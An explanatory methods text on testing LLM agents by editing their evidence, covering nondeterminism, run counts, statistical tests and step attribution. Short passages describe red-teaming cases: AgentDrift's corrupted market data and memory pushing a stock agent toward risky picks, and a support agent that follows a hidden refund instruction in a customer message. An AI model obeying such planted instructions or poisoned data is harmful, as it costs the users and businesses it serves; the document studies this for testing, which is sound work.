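Sun and colleagues tested whether a model that already judges a claim correctly keeps its verdict when the evidence is false. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence, either by swapping names, places and dates for others of the same type or by rewriting a passage to contradict the original. People then checked the edits.

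Three annotators then judged 100 of the edited passages, and the study reports their majority view. The passage still concerned the same claim in 95 cases, contained the intended factual conflict in 91, pointed to the intended wrong verdict in 88, and read fluently without obvious signs of machine generation in 92. The annotators agreed substantially, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.76. Passages with swapped entities passed more often than rewritten passages on all four criteria. The gap was largest for the presence of the conflict (94% against 88%).

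In the 12 cases that failed the verdict criterion, a model that kept its correct verdict would get credit for resisting evidence that was not clearly misleading. With only 100 passages sampled, the true pass rate on this criterion could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. Sun and colleagues counted a passage as valid if it passed the first three criteria, so it did not have to be plausible. The plausibility criterion covers fluency and signs of machine generation, and a fluent sentence about Biden's second term could pass it.

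The annotators saw only edited passages, so there is no comparable figure for original passages, some of which may also seem irrelevant or artificial. In a blind check, people would try to pick out the edited passages from a mix of edited and original ones. If they do no better than chance, the edits are at least not obvious to a human reader.

In the insurance test, the tester could also give the edited file to experienced claims handlers without telling them about the edit. If they do not deny the claim either, the agent's failure to deny it is not evidence of a fault.

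### Edits built from a causal model

Human checks catch contradictions after somebody has made the edit. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to prevent contradictions by specifying in advance which facts depend on which. They generate text from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determines each fact from the facts that influence it and random noise. They built three datasets this way: interviews with nurses about their work, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

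In the interviews, for example, a nurse's department depends on gender and race:

D = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε)

Here G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, R is a number that stands for the nurse's race, and ε is the noise. The result D is a code for the department, limited to the range 0 to 3, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatric care. In a published example, a male nurse with R = 0 works in psychiatric care. A noise value of 0.8 (invented, but consistent with the example) gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2.

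To change the nurse's gender, the method keeps the noise at 0.8, sets G to 0 and recalculates everything that depends on gender. The department becomes 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse now works in intensive care. GPT-4o then rewrites the interview from the new facts, using the same template and background details. The sampling temperature is zero, so the model adds no random variation.

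In the insurance case, the damage date would determine when the photographs were taken, when the invoice was issued and when the customer reported the damage. Moving the damage to January would move all of them, and the file would no longer contradict itself. But the test would then measure the effect of a later accident, and an agent that read only the photo report might respond just as strongly as one that read the invoice.

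The same feature makes LIBERTy a poor test of discrimination. In its job applications, gender affects an applicant's rating only through other facts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education too, so a model that ignored gender would still appear sensitive to it. A test for discrimination should change the gender and hold the qualifications fixed.

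Because Toker and colleagues wrote the equations, they can calculate how much changing one fact affects the outcome and compare that with a model's response. For each pair of texts, they add up the absolute changes in the model's predicted probability of each possible outcome, which gives a total between 0 and 2. In the nurse interviews, the models predicted whether the nurse would experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work.

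| Model | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 |
| Qwen-2.5 (trained on the data) | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (trained on the data) | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 |
| T5 (trained on the data) | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4o (not trained on the data) | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3.1 (not trained on the data) | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen-2.5 follows the true effects most closely among the trained models. But the score ignores direction, so a model could match the true figure even if it predicted less violence where the equations produce more.

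GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 could not have learned the invented equations, so their distance from the true effect is not an error. Toker and colleagues suggest that these models respond weakly to demographic facts because their developers trained them to. Some figures do not fit that explanation. GPT-4o responds more strongly to race in the nurse interviews than any other model, and both models respond less than those trained on the equations to symptoms such as headache and general weakness, which are not demographic.

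Toker and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the texts without access to the equations, which is closer to how most testers make edits. They estimated each effect from the edited texts and compared the estimates with those from LIBERTy's own pairs. The average error was 0.55, against 0.34 for the best alternative, which used similar existing texts that already had the desired value. The prompt listed which other facts the change could affect and which to keep fixed, but Gemini had to supply the new values of the affected facts itself. For example, the prompt might indicate that a nurse's department could change with gender, but not that this nurse should move to intensive care. The larger error therefore shows that Gemini's edits often measured a different effect from edits that follow the equations, though the edits may still have been plausible.

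The method that makes LIBERTy precise also makes it less realistic. All the texts are synthetic, and Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their equations simplify the real world. Thirteen people checked the results. They could find or infer 94.2% of the intended facts across the three datasets, but only 84.7% in the job applications. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 on whether the same person could have written both texts in two worlds that differed in the one fact.

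Rewriting the whole text also changes details that are not in the equations. In the nurse example, the interviewer greets him as James in the original, while the edited version opens without a name and with a new remark about how intense intensive care can be. These differences could partly account for a model's response to the pair, and replacing only the word "male" would have avoided them.

Nobody has the equations for a real insurance file, so the tester has to judge which documents a later accident would have changed. Changing only the invoice tests whether the agent uses it, but the new invoice may contradict the rest of the file. Changing every affected document tests how the agent responds to a later accident, but doesn't show which document it used. Running both versions would help distinguish an agent that ignores the date from one that notices the contradiction.

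## Telling an effect from run-to-run variation

An agent can give different decisions on the same file, so a difference between one original run and one edited run may not be caused by the edit. Matching decisions don't rule out an effect either. The tester has to measure how much the agent's decisions vary without an edit, then do enough runs to distinguish an effect from that variation.

### Why the same file can give different decisions

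A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so an agent should produce the same output every time it runs on the same input.

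Models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

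The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and it splits up long sums differently for small and large batches. The scores for one request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes out ahead, and the later text builds on that choice.

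Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. A test job on a smaller model slowed from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, a program for serving models. Setting a random seed isn't enough because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random draws but not the rounding.

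A few matching repeats don't prove that a setup is deterministic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt at temperature zero in five batch arrangements. Four gave the same text, but the fifth, a batch of eight identical prompts, diverged at token 58. Rounding is also more likely to change an answer when the agent is almost evenly split on a claim than when it is nearly certain. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions through four models alongside varying other prompts. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less.

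Agent outputs also vary for other reasons, such as a tool timing out in one run. Vendors may replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. If a tester makes all the original runs on Monday and all the edited runs on Thursday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the edit. Alternating between original and edited runs avoids this.

### How much agents vary

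Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on a benchmark of 500 software problems. They ran each combination of three models, two sets of agent software and two temperatures through the benchmark ten times. Within each combination, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs through the benchmark. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation for any agent.

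Those figures are averages over 500 problems, so they don't show most of the variation on any single problem. One agent solved 34.4% of problems per attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its result would vary between attempts on more than a third of the problems.

A tester who sets the temperature to zero to reduce variation may also be testing a worse agent than the one in use. One model in the study solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

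An agent that gives repeatable answers is not necessarily accurate. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran seven models on three synthetic financial tasks: sorting compliance alerts, checking trades against portfolio limits, and resolving data errors. The March 2026 version covers 4,705 runs. Across the 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between accuracy and the share of cases with the same decision in every run was −0.11 (95% interval −0.49 to 0.31). The first version had suggested a correlation of 0.45 using a related measure, but it relied on reconstructed data.

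The interval includes moderate negative correlations and weaker positive ones, so the study does not establish that repeatability and accuracy are unrelated. It does contain clear cases where one was high and the other low. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same decision in all eight runs on each of 50 compliance alerts, but it was right on only 38% of them. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts.

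A later revision of the paper, which covers 2,957 of the runs, gives reasons for caution about these figures. When the software could not find a decision in a model's answer to a compliance alert, it recorded "investigate", and the logs do not distinguish these entries from real choices. Some of Qwen's consistency may therefore come from how the software filled in missing decisions. The requests to the Claude models also left out the temperature setting, so those models ran at the vendor's default temperature, although the logs recorded zero.

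The models on local machines had eight runs per case, and the vendors' models had three. The difference matters because an agent with more runs has more chances to return different decisions. In Khatchadourian's example, an agent returns one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs of this agent will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, and eight runs with probability 43%. Comparing pairs of runs avoids the problem, because the expected share of pairs that differ doesn't depend on the number of runs.

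In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of runs to measure variation in an agent that makes medical decisions. They wrote 16 patient descriptions, ran the agent ten times on each without changing anything, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Overall, 8.7% of pairs differed. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Because the rate varies so much between models and decisions, a tester has to measure it for the agent, settings and output under test.

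### A fall in approvals from 70% to 50%

Suppose the insurance agent is less consistent than in the first example and approves the claim in 70% of runs on the original December file and 50% of runs on the edited January file (invented figures). If each original run is paired with an edited run at random, the pair flips from approval to denial with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and from denial to approval with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so half of the pairs flip. That rate overstates the response to the date, because two runs on the original file already differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

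The extra 8 points are not the effect of the edit. Bellibatlu and colleagues work out how the flip rate relates to it. With p₀ for the approval rate in the original arm and p₁ for the rate in the edited arm,

expected flip rate = ½ [2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The part in square brackets adds the rates at which two runs of the same arm disagree, here 0.42 and 0.50. Half of that sum is 0.46. The effect is −0.20, and adding its square, 0.04, gives a flip rate of 0.50. A 20-point fall in the approval rate therefore adds only 4 points to the flip rate, and a 10-point effect would add only 1 point.

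Comparing the flip rate only with the rate of disagreement within the original arm can be misleading. If approvals fell from 40% to 20%, 44% of pairs would flip, while two unedited runs would differ 48% of the time, so the edit would seem to have made the agent steadier. If the original approval rate were exactly 50%, the flip rate would be 50% whatever the edit did, even if the agent denied the claim in every edited run.

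The formula also applies to published flip rates. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions in several equivalent wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The excess of 10.6 points, or 0.106, is an average of squared effects. Its square root is about 0.33, so a change of wording typically moved the chance of a correct answer by something like 33 points, far more than the difference between the two flip rates.

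The difference between the two approval rates is easier to interpret than any flip rate, and it keeps the direction of the change. With n runs in each arm, its standard error is

√[(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n]

With 100 runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated 20-point fall, so it runs from a fall of about 7 points to a fall of about 33. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large. With 20 runs per arm, the same two rates would give an interval from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 10.

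A tester can work out beforehand how many runs to make. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, the number per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.20² ≈ 91

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, called *power*. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number, so a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 runs per arm. A fall from 90% to 15%, like the one in the first example, would show up in about ten.

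*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after an update, estimates that about 100 runs are enough to detect a 10-point drop with 90% power. But by the formula above, this agent would need about 470 runs per arm to detect a fall from 70% to 60% with the same power, because results vary much more at middling approval rates than near 0% or 100%. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so even the 182 runs needed to detect the 20-point effect would cost $910 to $2,730.

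Checking the result after every run and stopping once it becomes significant saves money, but it produces false positives far more often than 5% of the time, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to look like an effect. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. In Bhardwaj's own experiments, such a test used 78% fewer runs than a test with a fixed number of runs.

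Even with enough runs, a statistically significant result only means that the effect is probably not zero. In the example, the effect is real, but in half of the runs the agent still approves a file it should deny. The tester should report that 50% approval rate next to the effect, since it is the figure the insurer would care about.

### What the two rates leave open

Approval rates of 70% and 50% don't establish that the edit changed the decision in 20% of runs. To count the runs that the edit changed, the tester would have to know what each original run would have done with the January date and the same random draws. The table gives three possibilities for 100 such runs, all consistent with the two approval rates.

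| | Approval stays | Approval becomes denial | Denial becomes approval | Denial stays | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| No relation between the arms | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Most changes | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |

The share of runs that the edit changed can be anything from 20% to 80%. In the first row, the new date only turns approvals into denials. In the last row, it also turns every original denial into an approval, which would be very odd for an agent that compares dates. More runs would not show which row is correct, because they only make the two rates more precise. Giving both arms the same seed gets closer to an answer for a single model call, but once two runs take different steps, the same random number no longer applies to the same choice.

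What the tester can claim is that the edit lowered the probability of approval by about 20 points. That is enough for most purposes.

### More runs or more claims

Running the same claim file 1,000 times would measure the date's effect on that claim very precisely, but it would not show whether the date affects the insurer's other claims.

Suppose that on half of the claims the edit lowers the approval rate from 70% to 20%, and on the other half it raises the rate from 70% to 80% (invented figures). The average is again a fall of 20 points. The tester can afford 300 runs per arm, and can spend them on one run for each of 300 claims or on ten runs for each of 30. The standard error of the average effect is

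√[τ²/m + v/(mr)]

where m is the number of claims and r the number of runs per arm on each. The variance of the effect from claim to claim is τ², here 0.09. The run-to-run variance within a claim, added up over both arms, is v, here 0.37. More runs per claim shrink only the second term.

The 95% interval is 7.7 points either side of the estimate with 300 claims and 12.8 points with 30 claims, although the number of runs is the same. A tester who analysed the 30-claim design as if every run came from a different claim would still report 7.7 points. To avoid this error, the tester has to *cluster* by claim, which means treating all the runs on one claim as a group. The simplest way is to calculate one effect per claim and then analyse those 30 numbers.

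Testing more claims is more useful than repeating runs when the tester wants to estimate the average effect across claims. Repeated runs are necessary when the tester wants to know which claims respond to the edit, because a single pair of runs on a claim is very weak evidence about that claim.

Using the same claims in both arms also reduces noise, because some claims are much easier to approve than others. A *paired* analysis compares the decisions on each claim across the two arms. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for designs with one run per arm on each case. The test ignores cases where the decision stayed the same and counts how many of the rest flipped in each direction. If the edit does nothing, flips should be equally likely in either direction. Suppose 50 of 100 claims flip, 35 from approval to denial and 15 the other way. If the edit did nothing, a split at least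 this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

Pairing has no such benefit when all the runs come from one file. The first original run is no more closely related to the first edited run than to any other edited run, so the tester should compare the two rates.

One run per claim is safe only if nothing shifts all the runs in an arm together, as a model update could. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two methods that were each run once. The statistical test was right about those two runs, but it could not establish that the methods differed, because a single run of each gave no measure of how much each method varied from run to run.

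### Many edits, and effects that cancel

Once a test works, the tester will probably want to edit the policy number, the photographs and the name of the garage as well. If 20 edits have no effect and each gets its own test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each. Detecting the fall from 70% to 50% with 80% power then takes about 172 runs per arm instead of 91. A tester can use fewer runs by deciding beforehand which few edits matter, or by treating a first round of tests as a search and repeating the promising ones with new runs.

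Changing the comparison can also remove many apparent effects. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares edits with paraphrases that change a similar share of the text and so act as placebos. On MedPerturb, a collection of altered medical cases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant against this baseline, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. On a set of prompts about discrimination, no difference between demographic groups remained, although some raw effects were as large as a change from 50% to 73%.

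This baseline is stricter than a comparison with unedited runs, because it includes the agent's sensitivity to wording. Even an agent that gives the same output on every repeat may change its decision after an edit only because the wording changed. At temperature zero, Faghih and colleagues found that repeats of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. But if some paraphrases accidentally change the meaning, the baseline is too high and the test will miss real effects.

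An average can also miss effects that run in opposite directions, as in the income-prediction program that Galhotra and colleagues tested. Suppose the January date lowers the approval rate by 20 points on half of the claims and raises it by 20 on the other half. The average effect is zero, and McNemar's test will usually find nothing, however many claims there are. The flip rate will still exceed the average self-disagreement of the two arms by 4 points, because the excess is the average of the squared effects, which can't cancel. The tester needs repeated runs in both arms to measure self-disagreement, and many of them to detect so small an excess.

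### Supporting a claim of no effect

In the example with 20 runs per arm, the interval went from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 10. Because this result is not significant, a tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the date had no effect on the agent. The true effect in the example is a fall of 20 points, and the data are also consistent with a fall more than twice as large. A test with this many runs would miss the true effect about three times in four. Bhardwaj allows for such results with a third verdict, "inconclusive", next to pass and fail.

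Sometimes the tester really does want to show that nothing changed, for example after a placebo edit. An *equivalence test* is designed for this. The tester first sets a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data exclude a fall as large as the margin and also a rise as large as the margin. In practice, the 90% interval for the effect has to lie entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two checks uses a 5% error rate.)

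Suppose the margin is 10 points and the agent approves in 70 of 100 runs per arm. The estimated effect is zero, but the 90% interval extends 10.7 points in each direction, past the margin, so the test fails. If the edit truly has no effect, the tester needs about 360 runs per arm for an 80% chance of passing. Showing convincingly that an edit has no sizeable effect can take several times as many runs as detecting one.

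The tester has to base the margin on how the agent will be used, not on the data. An insurer, for example, might base it on how many wrong decisions per thousand claims it could tolerate. A tester who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always pick one wide enough to contain it.

An effect can also be statistically significant and lie inside the margin. With 2,000 runs per arm and approval rates of 70% and 66%, the 95% interval for the drop is about 1 to 7 points. The edit almost certainly has an effect, but one too small to matter by the tester's own standard. When the test covers many claims, the tester should also check for opposite effects on individual claims before concluding that the edit makes no difference, because such effects can cancel out in the average and an equivalence test on the average would then pass.

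## Testing agents that act in several steps

When an agent looks up its own evidence, the tester has to choose where in the run to edit the evidence and which later steps may change in response, and both choices affect what the result means.

### Where the edit enters

Suppose the insurance agent now starts with a short claim form and fetches the other documents with tools. The tester can put the January date in the form, in the text that a tool returns at one step, or in the database that the tool reads.

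Changing the date on the claim form can affect everything the agent does, including which tools it calls. An insurer can use this test to find out how the agent would handle a January claim, but the test doesn't show at which step the date mattered.

Editing one tool result keeps the earlier steps identical. The tester pauses the run when the agent opens the invoice, changes the date in the returned text, and lets the agent continue. This shows how the agent responds to the date given everything it has already read. However, the database still holds the December date, so an agent that opens the invoice again will find a contradiction the tester did not intend.

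Changing the database avoids that contradiction because every later call returns the January date. Turk's tool-based cancer test worked this way. The edit also changes the input to any other tool that reads the record, such as a fraud check, so the measured effect includes that tool's response as well as the agent's.

A tester can also edit the agent's history, the record of earlier steps that it reads before each new one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn that an edited history may no longer match the environment. If the agent has already paid a claim and the tester deletes the payment from its history, the money has still left the account. The agent may then pay the claim again, or find a payment it has no record of making.

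A model's response to the same text can depend on where the text appears. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved false claims, without changing a character, from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move.

### Total and direct effects

For example, an agent might handle an insurance claim for damage on 10 January 2026. The agent searches the customer's records, opens one document from the results, and decides whether to approve the claim. In the original run, the top result reads "Policy, valid to 31 December 2025". The agent opens the policy and denies the claim. The tester changes the top result to "Renewal form, received 28 December 2025". The agent now opens the renewal form, which confirms cover for 2026, and approves the claim.

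The *total effect* of this edit on the approval rate includes the effect of the agent switching to a different document, while the *direct effect* excludes it. To measure the direct effect, the tester shows the agent the edited search result, gives it the policy no matter which document it asks for, and then lets it decide.

Write S for the search result, with s for the original and s′ for the edited version, and M for the document the agent reads, with m for the policy. Then

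total effect = E[Y | do(S = s′)] − E[Y | do(S = s)]

direct effect = E[Y | do(S = s′, M = m)] − E[Y | do(S = s, M = m)]

In an invented example, the agent always opens the policy in the original arm and approves 10% of the time. After the edit, it approves 80% of the time if it can choose its document and 25% of the time if the tester gives it the policy. The total effect is 70 percentage points and the direct effect is 15. The other 55 points are the *mediated effect*, which comes from the change of document. An insurer worried about wrong payments needs the total effect, while an engineer deciding whether to work on the agent's searches or its final judgement needs the mediated and direct effects.

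The direct effect is measured in a situation that the agent would rarely create. For example, an agent that asks for a renewal form but receives an old policy may conclude that the form is missing. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) recommends reporting how often the agent would still have taken the held step after the earlier step changed. If it would have done so one time in ten, the direct effect describes unusual behaviour.

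Direct and mediated effects can also oppose each other. Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that supports approval but causes a later check to raise a flag. The total effect could then be near zero even though the direct and mediated effects are both large. The share of the total that passed through later steps also becomes meaningless. In one of Mahale's calculations, the total effect is 0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10, so the mediated effect is 0.40, or 133% of the total. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share but noticed the problem before collecting any data.

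### Deleting one search result

A document that doesn't contain the answer can still matter because of what it leads the agent to do next. In *Bridge Evidence*, a search agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage didn't mention her party, but it identified her as Linda Lingle, which gave the agent a name to search for.

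The experiment covered 1,000 questions and 23,322 deletions, each removing one document. Each deletion's score combined how much worse the final answer and the next search became with how many more turns the agent took. A model also tried to answer each question from the deleted document alone, which measured how useful the document was by itself. The rank correlation between this usefulness and the deletion score was −0.026, so the two were almost unrelated.

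*Bridge Evidence* also reports that 35.7% of the documents helped the agent but not the isolated reader, though it notes that this is not a separate finding. Only 3.3% of documents helped the reader, so almost any document that helped the agent falls into this group. The figure would be 35.6% if the two measures were unrelated. Replacing the reader with relevance scores from search software gave a similar correlation (−0.016), but this comparison left out the 59% of cases in which two such scores disagreed.

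Noise in the replays could account for part of the result, because it pulls any correlation towards zero. The agent ran at temperature zero on fixed hardware, which limits the noise, but the paper reports no replays with nothing deleted. The averages are also a reason for caution, because deleting a document improved the final answer slightly on average, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the agent took 0.13 more turns. Some documents may have helped a lot while others misled the agent. Many deletions may also have just sent the agent down a different route that was no better or worse on average.

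The combined score adds up outcomes of unequal importance. One extra turn counts for 0.2, while a drop of 0.3 in answer quality counts for 0.15. A deletion that saved a turn but lowered answer quality by 0.3 would therefore count as an improvement. Reporting the three changes separately would avoid this.

The paper's explanation is that useful documents supply names for the next search. Names more typical of relevant than irrelevant documents appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This comparison involves no edit, and the agent may have searched for some of those names anyway because the question mentioned them. A direct test would replace "Linda Lingle" in the passage with an invented name and check whether the agent searches for it.

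### Corrupted data throughout a conversation

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent by editing tool results throughout a conversation. The agent recommends stocks and keeps a short memory of each client. It had two 23-turn conversations with each of ten clients, one with correct market data and news and one with corrupted versions. The corrupted data reversed the risk scores, so Tesla's score changed from 5, the maximum, to 1. Other figures were altered to match, and added headlines presented speculative stocks as safe.

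Across seven models, 65% to 93% of turns in the corrupted sessions included a stock too risky for the client's stated tolerance. Clean sessions also included such a stock in 46% to 78% of turns, so the corrupted-session figures alone don't measure the effect of the corruption. With only ten stocks available, an agent that lists three to five will often exceed a cautious client's limit. A more informative measure is how far the riskiest stock exceeded that limit. This excess was larger in the corrupted sessions for every model, by an average of 0.13 to 0.48 points on the risk scale.

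A standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed between the clean and corrupted sessions, because it scores risky and safe stocks similarly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.744 to 0.723. A tester who had recorded only this measure would have concluded that the corruption had little effect.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the clean sessions and measured how much the recommended lists differed, on a scale where 0 means identical lists. Models on local machines gave identical lists each time. Lists from models on vendors' servers differed by 0.174 to 0.230 between runs. The corruption produced differences of 0.267 to 0.670, so its effect went beyond ordinary variation.

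Some of the study's smaller effects are less certain. When only the headlines were false, Claude Sonnet's lists differed from the clean ones by 0.176. Wu and colleagues call this significant, but it is about the same size as the smallest difference between two clean sessions on a vendor's server. As with a flip rate, ordinary variation would put this figure above zero even if the false headlines had no effect.

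The corruption can reach a recommendation through the data the agent reads in that turn, or through false information the agent saved to memory earlier. Each turn starts with only the client's message and the memory in context, so only the memory carries over from earlier turns. Holding the memory at its clean values therefore isolates the direct effect of the current data.

In tests on Claude Sonnet, corrupting only the current data changed the lists by 0.314, corrupting only the memory by 0.186, and corrupting both by 0.384. The current data clearly matter, but the change from corrupting memory is within ordinary variation. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the paper that covers eight models, reports that corrupting only the current turn still produces 95% of the violations. This is consistent with the Sonnet results, although many of those violations would presumably occur with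 clean data too.

Wu and colleagues also estimated the direct effect from turns in which the memory happened to be the same in both sessions. They acknowledge that such turns may not be typical. For example, the memory might change little when a client has very clear preferences.

The clients' messages came from recorded conversations and stayed the same whatever the agent recommended. A real client who asked for something cautious and was offered Tesla might object. The test leaves out that objection and how the agent would have responded.

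### Finding the step that mattered

After a run goes wrong, a developer may want to know which step to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund does the damage, but it only carries out a decision the agent has already made.

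Shah's software can force a different action at a step, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model. To find the step responsible for a bad outcome, it uses *resampling*, which reruns the agent from a chosen step to the end with nothing changed. It repeats this many times and compares how often the runs end badly with the original outcome. If rerunning from a step often prevents the bad outcome, that step seems to matter.

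However, resampling one step means resampling all the later ones too, so an irrelevant early step appears important because repeating it gives the agent another chance at the decisive step. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically detectable effect, and calls it the point of commitment. Shah validated the method only on small simulated chains with known causes.

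### A four-step chain

Mahale uses a toy model to show why the size of an effect cannot identify the decisive step in Shah's method. The model has four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. Idle step A, a retrieval and idle step B are independent coin tosses. A tool call then copies the value of the retrieval with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome depends only on the retrieval and the tool call:

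Y = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

In the original run, the retrieval gives 1, the tool call copies it, and Y is 1.

Resampling idle step A with fresh randomness tosses the retrieval's coin again. The retrieval and the tool call each average 0.5, so Y averages 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Resampling the retrieval tosses the same coin and also gives −0.50. The two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more repeats would not show a difference between them.

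Alternatively, the later steps can reuse the random numbers from the original run. Resampling idle step A then leaves the retrieval at 1, and the effect is exactly zero. Resampling the retrieval changes it to 0 half the time, and the tool call copies the new value, so the effect is still −0.50. The table also gives the direct effect, which is measured with later steps held at their original values.

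| Resampled step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle step A | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Idle step B | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Using the original randomness solves the problem in this run, but it fails in about one run in ten, when the random number makes the tool call reverse the retrieval. The tool call is then 0 when the retrieval is 1, and 1 when the retrieval is 0, so their contributions cancel and Y is 0.5 either way. Resampling the retrieval therefore has an effect of exactly zero, the same as for an idle step.

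The retrieval still matters in such a run. If the retrieval was originally 1 and the tester holds the tool call at 0, changing the retrieval to 0 lowers Y from 0.5 to 0. Resampling makes that change half the time, so the direct effect is −0.25. With fresh randomness, Y again averages 0.5, the same as in the original run, so the effect doesn't show up.

The cancellation is exact only when the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the effect in the same run would be −0.10. Mahale derived the result on a toy model, so it shows that a step with zero effect is not necessarily idle, but not how often this happens in real agents. Mahale designed an experiment on a working system but had no such system to run it on.

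Shah's rule does not use effect sizes, so it can still separate tied steps. Mahale applied it to 60 simulated runs of the chain, and it selected the tool call every time. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval had the largest effect with original randomness. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became fixed, while the other measure identifies the step whose own value made the difference. The result of Shah's rule also depends on the number of repeats. Resampling the tool call in the original run changes its value only 10% of the time, so with five repeats there is a 59% chance that the value never changes and the rule selects an earlier step.

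Resampling also fails when the agent always takes the same action at a step, because repeating the action changes nothing, even if the action is important. Editing the evidence avoids this problem because the tester supplies the new value.

Comparing two arms also avoids the tie. Idle step A scores −0.50 only because Shah's method compares many new continuations with one original run that happened to end at 1. If the tester instead sets idle step A to 0 in one arm and 1 in the other, and lets both continue with fresh randomness, Y averages 0.5 in both, so the effect is zero. Doing the same with the retrieval gives averages of 0.05 and 0.95. The comparison measures a step's effect on such runs in general, which is what a sensitivity test usually needs, but it doesn't establish why one particular run ended as it did.

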